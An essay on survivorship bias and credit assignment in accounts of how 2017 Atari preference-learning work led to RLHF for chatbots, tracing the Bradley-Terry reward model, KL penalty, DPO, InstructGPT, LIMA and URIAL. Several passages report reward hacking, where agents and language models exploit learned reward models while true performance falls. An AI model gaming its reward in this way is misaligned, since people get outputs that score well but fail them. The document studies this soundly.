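# Survivorship bias and retrospective credit in accounts of toy alignment results that scaled

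## What can go wrong in a story about a toy result that scaled?

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people intend, and to keep them doing it as they grow more capable. Much of their work uses toy settings, which are deliberately small or artificial experiments that stand in for a problem researchers expect in powerful systems. Examples include a simple video game, a gridworld (a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves) and a tiny neural network. People can reasonably doubt whether such experiments teach much about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Defenders of toy work often answer with examples of toy results that later mattered. This answer can go wrong in two ways. The first is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted or succeeded without seeing the others. The second is a mistake in retrospective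 credit, the credit people give an earlier work once they know how things turned out.

Researchers work on toy problems for practical reasons. The system that worries them may not exist yet, and where something close to it does exist, training it is expensive and the right behaviour is often a matter of opinion. A video game keeps a score. Researchers can hide it from the agent, teach the agent some other way, and then check the score to see whether the teaching worked. Games are also cheap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper behind the best-known success story, puts the human labour for 5,000 judgements at about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the rented computer at about $700 a month. The drawback is that a result may depend on the simplicity that made it affordable.

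### How developers make a chatbot

Developers train language models like those behind ChatGPT in three main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus and picks up grammar, facts and many skills. At this point it just continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and pick the better one, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well on the reward model.

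Why comparisons? Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, gives the usual reason, which is that judging is far easier than writing. Someone who could not produce a decent poem about a goldfish can still choose between two. The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

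P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score combines honesty, tone, length and everything else people care about in an answer into a single number, and Lambert thinks no one can optimise that number perfectly.

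### The standard story and its two weak points

The standard story, in its simplest form, is that toy alignment work is useful in practice because researchers showed on Atari games in 2017 that an agent could learn from human preferences, and the same method later turned language models into usable chatbots.

Nobody disputes the 2017 demonstration, but the word "turned" is a claim about causes, and that is where the story can go wrong. A chatbot goes through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, and all three stages depend on years of work on network design and a great deal of computing power. Crediting the toy result with what those other things did is a credit error. The quantity to look for is the toy result's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work.

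Suppose, using invented figures, that people find 20 answers in 100 useful from the pretrained model, 55 after supervised fine-tuning and 75 after RLHF. A story that compares only the first and last figures credits RLHF with 55 additional useful answers, when 20 is closer. Even those 20 depend on the earlier stages, because RLHF on an untrained network would have achieved nothing. The Atari paper's share of the credit also depends on what would have happened without it. If another group would have trained language models on comparisons a year later anyway, the paper brought those 20 answers forward by a year. Some credit may also belong to earlier work. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites previous research on preference-based learning and on TAMER, a framework for shaping agents through human reinforcement.

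"Therefore" is a different kind of claim because it generalizes from one example to toy alignment work as a whole. Even if the Atari paper deserves all of its reputation, one success, or even five, would look the same whether most toy results in the field carry over or only one in a hundred does. Judging toy work by the results people still talk about is a selection error. The failures are hard to find, since nobody builds on them or mentions them in talks ten years later, and some were never published.

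Survivorship bias and mistaken credit are separate errors, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. A historian who worked out exactly how much each earlier result contributed to RLHF still wouldn't know how often toy work succeeds. Tracing every toy result from 2017 would help with that question, but the count could still include results that were only associated with a later success and didn't contribute to it.

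### Wald's missing bombers

The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military examines bombers that have returned from missions, finds many holes in the fuselage and few in the engines, and plans to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, objects that the planes hit in the engines did not come back, so the military armours the engines instead.

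The reasoning is sound, and Wald's own example shows how it works. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a posthumous reprint of his wartime memoranda, describes a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Investigators can examine the 202 holes in the returning planes, but they can't examine the 41 planes that didn't return.

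Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and assume that earlier hits do not change it. Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home and every hit could be counted. The share of planes that really do return with two hits is the share that would have taken two dummy hits, multiplied by q². Turned round, the dummy share is the observed share divided by q². The same goes for one, three and four hits. Since the dummy shares must add up to the whole fleet, less the 60% without a hit,

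0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 1 − 0.600

and q comes out at about 0.85. A hit therefore downs a plane some 15% of the time, an estimate that takes account of the 41 lost planes without anyone having seen them.

Next Wald asked where a hit does the most harm. If bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, the engines, which make up 35 of the plane's 130 square feet, should have 26.9% of the holes. On the returning planes they have 39 of the 202, or 19.3%. The shortfall comes from the planes that went down. The chance of surviving an engine hit is then 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

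| Part | Share of area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take one.

Wald's calculation depends on how many planes set out and where bullets tend to land, and neither can be learned from the returning planes alone. Wald pointed out that if all the holes on the returning planes are in one area, it could be that bullets never hit the other area or that every hit there is fatal, and the survivors' damage can't show which. He suggested firing dummy bullets and recording where they hit. The problem is worse for toy alignment results, because nobody has a reliable count even of how many there were to begin with.

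In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared the popular version with the surviving records, using a 1984 guide to the memoranda by the statisticians Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego. The mathematics needs little correction. The example he takes from Mangel and Samaniego, in which 380 of 400 planes return and q is 0.851, is Wald's own. The dramatic part of the story has less support. Casselman found eight very technical memoranda, only one of them about which parts of a plane are vulnerable, and two vague references to the subject in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a member of the group, neither of which mentions Wald. A later note by Wallis supports part of the story. He recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald reasoned from evenly spread hits to the opposite conclusion.

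Casselman also writes that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. That goes slightly too far, since Wald's comments on his results do suggest using them as a guide to placing armour. Phil DePoy, who issued the reprint, also wrote in its cover memo that analysts had applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars. But the records do not support the story's ending, in which the generals take Wald's advice and move the armour. The favourite parable about survivorship bias is therefore itself a case of retrospective credit, since later tellers attached a decision and an outcome to a solid piece of mathematics.

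### Four things that "it scaled" can mean

Whether a toy result scaled is less clear-cut than whether a bomber came back, so the phrase "the same method" in the standard story also needs care. When people say that a toy result transferred to large models, they may mean any of four things.

People who say a toy result scaled may mean that the same phenomenon appears in larger systems. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games and reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the learned reward model without doing what people wanted. Lambert describes a related problem in language models, where training too hard against a reward model amplifies subtle biases in the preference data. If the two have the same cause, the Atari results were an early warning of a real problem,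 whether or not anyone acted on it.

Or they may mean that the method works, in that it does for a large model what it did in the toy setting. For preference learning, this would mean that a reward model steers a language model towards answers people like better. A method can work and still go largely unused. Lambert counts written critiques and labels on individual words or passages as richer signals than a choice between two whole answers, but developers rarely use them extensively because they are harder to collect.

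Adoption is a separate matter, and probably the easiest to verify. Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains on preference data uses pairwise comparisons. But developers have their own reasons for adopting a method. He argues that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences, and that developers have since moved towards using it to make models effective. Companies keep their training closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions given to human raters.

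In the loosest sense of "scaled", only ideas and skills carry over. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Atari paper by Ibarz and colleagues, later co-founded Anthropic, whose early Claude models learned from human comparisons on an eight-point scale. He presumably took something with him from the Atari work, but an author list cannot show what it was or how much it mattered. Claims of this sort are very hard to refute, since almost any research project leaves somebody better trained.

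A single story can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose language models game their reward models as the Atari agents did, but a fix that worked for the agents does nothing for the language models. "The toy result scaled" is then true of the phenomenon but not of the method. The preference-learning story has a milder version of the same problem. The Atari work did scale in the sense that developers now train reward models on human comparisons. But that adoption is poor evidence for the much bigger claim that the work gave chatbots the values people wanted them to have.

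## What did the Atari experiments show, and which parts reached language models?

The training methods for the Atari agents and for chatbots, which some people call "the same method", each have about a dozen parts. Some parts of the Atari method reached language models almost unchanged. Others were gone by the time of the next Atari paper, and several parts that language models depend on came from work on other problems.

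### Learning a game from two-second clips

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind started with an agent that knew nothing about its game. It received the screen image and chose joystick moves, but the researchers blacked out the score. They also withheld the signals for losing a life or finishing a game, because these would have revealed part of the goal.

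Three processes then ran at the same time. The agent played, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward predicted by the current reward model. Software cut the play into clips one to two seconds long and sent them in pairs to a person, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The reward model trained on the answers as they came in. Most of the people were contractors. For the Atari games, their instructions were to play the game for five minutes, then judge only what happened in each clip and ignore how the agent had got there. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

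The reward model gives every moment of play a number, and a clip's total is the sum of those numbers, 25 of them in an Atari clip. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' totals into P, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are ½.

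In an invented example from Pong, the agent knocks the ball past its opponent in clip 1, and the ball just goes back and forth in clip 2. A half-trained reward model gives the clips totals of 0.8 and −0.4. The difference is 1.2, so P, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1, is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. People misclick, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes 77% to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05, or 74%. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.74, or 0.30. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.26, or 1.35, and training pushes harder to lower clip 1's total and raise clip 2's. The allowance for random answers also limits the effect of a mistake. It keeps the probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss on any one answer can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

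The person's answer does not show which of the 25 moments mattered. The reward model can learn this only from many comparisons, as balls that get past the opponent repeatedly appear in the preferred clips. It can then score every moment of play, although people have looked at less than 1% of what the agent does. The researchers estimate that this reduces the human interaction needed by roughly a factor of a thousand.

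They also added some refinements, three of which matter for what came later. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and averaged the outputs. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. They spread the questions throughout training, starting with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play in the Atari games and asking the rest as the agent improved.

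### How good were the results?

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as moving a one-legged hopper to the right, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also ran the tasks with a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as the program's, depending on the task, except on one task where they did better.

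The seven Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 queries for each game, and on most games the agent trained on their answers did about as well as one trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on only 3,300 synthetic labels came close to those trained on the real score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders, training on synthetic labels never matched training on the real score. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat training on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never cleared the first level. The researchers thought short clips of that game might be confusing.

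The backflip is closer to what developers later wanted from language models, because nobody had a formula for a good backflip. The hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move after 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The evidence for this is a video, as there was no score to check.

All the results with real human feedback come from one run per task. The curves for synthetic labels average three runs for Atari and five for the robots. Reinforcement learning varies a good deal from run to run, so one run can show that a task is learnable from human answers but gives little indication of how reliably. The results are therefore solid evidence that the method can work on these tasks, but much weaker evidence for fine comparisons between human and synthetic labels.

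The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. Choosing queries by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start was worse. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on a beginner's play and captured only part of what makes a game go well. The researchers concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training.

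A year later Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the games and replaced Space Invaders with three that require a lot of exploration: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. It beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outperformed a human in Pong and Enduro. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because it never found any good behavior for people to prefer.

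The researchers dropped the ensemble and picked clips at random, because choosing clips by ensemble disagreement brought no improvement and slowed things down. But their experiments supported the rule that labels should keep coming in during training. When they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When labels kept coming in, the labeller could mark an exploit as bad soon after the agent found it, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking.

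Human labels also caused problems. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

### From joysticks to GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Three of the eight researchers, including Christiano, had worked on the 2017 paper. They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). The tasks were to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so that they didn't have to read the same prompt several times.

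The big difference from Atari was the starting point. GPT-2 could already write, and the danger was that training would ruin this. When the team trained a small model to score well on an automatic measure of cheerfulness with nothing to hold it back, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text 1,000 times as likely, ln(π/ρ) is 6.9. With β at 0.1, the setting for news summaries, the text loses 0.69 points, which is large compared with the spread of scores for ordinary texts, which the team scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the model's texts is the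 Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Ziegler and colleagues credit this KL penalty to earlier work on melodies and dialogue. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a tune. Tunes generated by such networks tend to wander, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory. They also penalised it for drifting from a fixed copy of the original network, which preserved what it had learned from real melodies. They did the same with strings that describe molecules. This work used no human comparisons and appeared the year before the Atari paper.

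For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose text labellers preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Collecting all the labels beforehand worked as well as collecting them during training. This differed from the Atari result, perhaps because the style task needed so little data.

On summarization, by contrast, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers" after 60,000 comparisons. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and their main skill was skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. But the trained models won only 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 40% on news against a program that just copied the first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary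 was accurate. If so, as with the Pong annotators, the reward model learned what people rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

On summaries, the model trained on labels collected during training won about 65% of comparisons with one trained on labels collected beforehand. The team still came to regret this setup, because a bug in any one part broke the whole run and a labeller could do poor work for a long time before anyone noticed. They decided to collect labels in batches from then on.

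### What later developers kept, and what they replaced

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with Christiano leading the team. They went back to comparing pairs, sent large batches to labellers they had trained closely, and retrained the models between batches. They also began with supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by people. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised fine-tuning. So much changed at once between 2019 and 2020, including the size of the models, that nobody can say which change improved the summaries.

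Collecting labels in batches keeps the reward model fixed while the language model trains against it, an arrangement that failed in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. It could work for summaries partly because of the KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to the kind of text that people have judged. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, even as the reward model's predictions stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgement. The reward hacking seen in the Atari agents therefore recurred in language models. The Atari researchers had relied on a steady supply of fresh labels to prevent it, whereas the main defence within a round of language model training was the KL penalty, which came from work on music.

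Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 system from scratch with different language models and published everything. They found the same pattern, with larger models gaining more, which is good evidence that the method works outside the group that invented it. They kept the KL penalty and used a single reward model. For reinforcement learning they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that neither Atari paper used.

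A newer method does without the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from a mathematical fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used to check their results. For a given reward r and a given β, the best possible model gives a text y the probability

π(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

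r(y) = β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z

Computing Z would mean adding up over every possible text, but Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt. It therefore cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference:

d = β ln(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β ln(π(B)/ρ(B))

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made answer A 100 times more likely and answer B 100 times less likely. Then d is 0.1 × (4.6 + 4.6), or 0.92, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 72%. Because this prediction comes from the language model's own probabilities, developers can adjust the model directly until its predictions fit people's choices, without training a separate reward model.

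*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results as good as or better than those of PPO with almost no tuning, but leaves open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues list several large models that developers have aligned with the method, including Mixtral 8x7B. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the method still has the KL constraint, since the original model ρ remains in the formula.

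Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers practice up to 2026, that developers usually train only on which answer people preferred, even when people also say how strongly they prefer it. Vendors deliver the labels in weekly batches. Developers want people to judge answers from the current family of models, which is a looser version of the Atari rule about labels. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, but outsiders don't know what share they supply for the latest models.

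| Part of the recipe | Atari, 2017 and 2018 | Language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Pairs of clips | Best of four in 2019, pairs since 2020, now often judged by AI | Kept |
| Preference formula | Bradley-Terry on clip totals | Bradley-Terry on whole answers | Kept |
| Separate reward model | Yes | Yes with PPO, no with direct preference optimisation | Kept, optional since 2023 |
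| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | Yes, with three different algorithms | PPO, or none with direct preference optimisation | Kept, optional since 2023 |
| A reward for every moment | Yes | One score for the whole answer | Changed |
| Labels collected during training | Needed to prevent reward hacking | Batches between rounds | Loosened |
| Ensemble of reward models | 2017 only | One reward model | Dropped |
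| Queries chosen by disagreement | 2017 only | Not in the 2019 or 2020 work | Dropped |
| Allowance for random answers | 10% | Not in the 2019, 2020 or 2024 loss | Dropped |
| Pretrained starting point | Random networks; pretrained vision layers helped slightly in 2018 | Language model and reward model both start pretrained | From language research |
| KL penalty | None | Standard, and implicit in direct preference optimisation | From Jaques and colleagues |
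| Supervised training first | Imitation of an expert in 2018 | Standard since 2020 | From language research, with an Atari precedent |

The row on pretraining doesn't show that the Atari result was reversed in language models. Ibarz and colleagues tried copying the agent's network into the reward model so that it would not have to learn visual features from scratch, and found that this made training unstable. In language models, starting the reward model from a copy of the language model is routine. Someone guided by the Atari result would have avoided a step that later worked well.

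The parts that lasted were also the least original. The formula dates from 1952, and Christiano and his colleagues wrote in 2017 that others had already considered learning a reward from human feedback and then optimising it. They claimed to be the first to show that this could work with deep neural networks on hard tasks, using a practical amount of human feedback. Most of the refinements they added to achieve this have since been dropped.

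The later papers differ in how much they credit this work. Ziegler and colleagues say they are following the 2017 paper when they ask people to choose among answers. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to research on ranking search results and call the Atari papers related research. This is only weak evidence that the Atari work influenced them less, because Christiano led the team and already knew his own experiment.

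The number of rows in each group also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. The KL penalty, for instance, has a purpose only when a reward is pulling the model away from its starting point, and in 2019 that reward came from a model trained on human choices, as it had in the Atari experiments.

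## How much of RLHF's success came from pretraining?

The closest thing to a natural experiment on this question took place at OpenAI in mid-2017. Christiano has recalled that he and a colleague, Alec Radford, built a prototype that applied preference learning to LSTM language models, and that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and later chatbots, had not yet come out. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues, a team that included both men, tried again with a pretrained transformer, and 5,000 comparisons were enough to change how the model wrote.

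The method seems to have stayed the same while the base model improved, so the better model probably explains much of the difference in results, but the comparison has limits. An LSTM language model also learns by predicting text, so the two attempts compare weaker and stronger pretraining, and neither tests RLHF without it. The 2019 project also had a larger team, new software for training big models and two more years of experience. Christiano's account doesn't give the prototype's task, the number of comparisons or any measure of how badly it did, and "not promising enough" is a judgement about how researchers should spend their time. The episode does show that the Atari result didn't immediately carry over to language.

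We have good reasons to expect the base model to matter this much. Scoring text well requires understanding language, which is why Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the pretrained language model. On the style tasks, training with 5,000 labels worked about as well as training with 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that such tasks need little data because pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

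People also can't reward good behaviour until a model produces some, which is why the 2018 Atari agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge when trained on comparisons alone. A network that produced random letters would have the same problem, but GPT-2 could offer labellers four readable continuations before any preference training began.

### What InstructGPT's win rates measure

By 2022 OpenAI had applied RLHF to GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company trained the model to follow its customers' instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors. The supervised stage used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise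 comparisons. The team then used PPO to train the language model against the reward model, and called the result InstructGPT.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time. It still won 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the help of a few-shot prompt, a set of worked examples placed in front of the request. (Two of the researchers had spent an hour each competing to find the best one.)

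None of these results measures the effect of RLHF alone. InstructGPT also went through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing it with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of both stages. The small InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 had also been pretrained. Its win shows that tuning helped more than a hundredfold increase in parameters on the requests OpenAI's customers were sending, but it doesn't show what tuning could do for a network without pretraining.

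Isolating RLHF's effect requires two models with the same pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, only one of which then went through RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues had such a pair at full size. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time (± 2 points), a substantial effect given that 50% would mean no difference.

Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts a win rate w into a lead of ln(w / (1 − w)) points. The RLHF model's win rate of 85% over plain GPT-3 is a lead of 1.73 points, and its win rate of 73.4% over the supervised model is a lead of 1.01 points. By this rough estimate, RLHF supplied a little under 60% of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning supplied the rest.

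I would be a mistake to lean on that figure, though.

The 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3 converts to a lead of 0.90, which would place prompted GPT-3 slightly above the supervised model, but the labellers' ratings placed it below. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the disagreement, so the data don't support an estimate more precise than "somewhere around half".

Even the comparison with the supervised model doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT also learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the supervised model was not trained on. If the contractors had spent the hours they spent ranking outputs on writing more demonstrations, the supervised model might have closed part of the gap. The kind of demonstration also matters. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both models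 did slightly worse than the supervised model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts of the sort customers write.

The same work contains evidence that pretraining mattered. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, and InstructGPT wrote the story. Its French must have come almost entirely from pretraining, while tuning trained it to answer. The researchers chose this example by hand and didn't measure how often this happens. They do report that plain GPT-3 answered their example question about code roughly half the time, so in that case it already had the ability but wasn't reliable.

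Ouyang and colleagues also report the compute used in each stage in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. The two tuning stages together therefore used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. But compute is a poor guide to how much credit each stage deserves, since a stage can be indispensable while using little compute, or can waste much of what it uses.

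### How far a prompt or a thousand examples can go

If pretraining supplies most of what makes a chatbot useful, a strong base model should need very little tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with an untuned model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and put them before each request. The model then responded in the same manner.

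On the researchers' own test of about 200 pairs of answers, the prompt of 14 conversations made models pick the more helpful, honest or harmless answer more often, and the improvement grew with model size. Scores on harmlessness rose too, although the prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. On programming problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so its effect depended on the pretraining.

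Askell and colleagues also found evidence for learning from preferences. They trained some models to imitate good answers and others to score answers, then checked how often each kind could pick the better of two. The scoring models did much better when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. There was little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to turn better recognition of good answers into better writing, but these experiments didn't test that.

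In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged the resulting model's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65% of 300 test prompts, and as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43%.

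These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57% of cases. The more serious problem is that LIMA and DaVinci003 were built on different base models. The comparison shows that one company's base model plus 1,000 examples could compete with another company's base model plus RLHF, but not what RLHF would have added to LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues did hold the base model fixed in one comparison, in which LIMA beat a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. That is good evidence that well-chosen examples beat numerous ones, but both models had only supervised training.

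Human preferences also entered LIMA through its 1,000 training examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the researchers took top answers with a score of at least 10 from readers' votes. Readers had therefore compared the answers for free before training began.

LIMA was weakest on malicious prompts and in multi-turn conversation. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In conversation it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to its training data, it failed in 1 of 46. The improvement supports their hypothesis, since 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a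 weak answer.

Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) returned to prompting in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, with a much shorter prompt and a better control. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three sample answers before the request, about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in all. They applied it to Meta's Llama-2 base models and compared the answers with those from Meta's own RLHF versions of the same models. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety.

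| Llama-2 model | Base model, request only | Base model with URIAL | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the base model and the RLHF version for the smaller model, and slightly more than the whole gap for the larger one. Because each row compares models with the same pretraining, this is the best evidence here that RLHF mostly draws out what a strong base model can already do.

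Lin and colleagues also took replies from a tuned Llama-2 model and checked, at each position, which token the base model would have chosen given the same preceding text. The base model would have picked the same token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

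Counting the tokens on which the tuned and base models differ understates the effect of tuning. In a 200-token reply, 7% is 14 tokens, and one of those may determine whether the model helps or refuses. After "I'm sorry", the base model will also finish the refusal, so every remaining token counts as agreement. The biggest differences come early in the reply, where they have the most influence on the rest.

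URIAL is also flawed evidence of what would have happened without RLHF. Lin and colleagues wrote their sample answers in the structured, engaging style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they had noticed that people like it, and they adapted their instructions from Llama-2's chat version. GPT-4 did most of the grading. The prompt needed no preference training, but its writers could copy from models that had been through it. Lin and colleagues also don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in every case, and expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

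*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) examines that exception. It compares fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the 1,000 LIMA examples with fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples from the task itself. The tasks were school mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Training on the task-specific examples gave far better results on both, so post-training can improve more than style. This weakens the claim that tuning is superficial, but the training was supervised, so the result isn't evidence that RLHF deserves more credit.

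### The model that people mistook for RLHF

In 2022 many outside observers mistakenly thought text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's improved versions of GPT-3, was trained with RLHF, because it was good at following instructions and OpenAI had just published the InstructGPT work. An online essay on "mode collapse", a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, attributed this tendency in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. The essay's author issued a correction after OpenAI described how it had trained its models.

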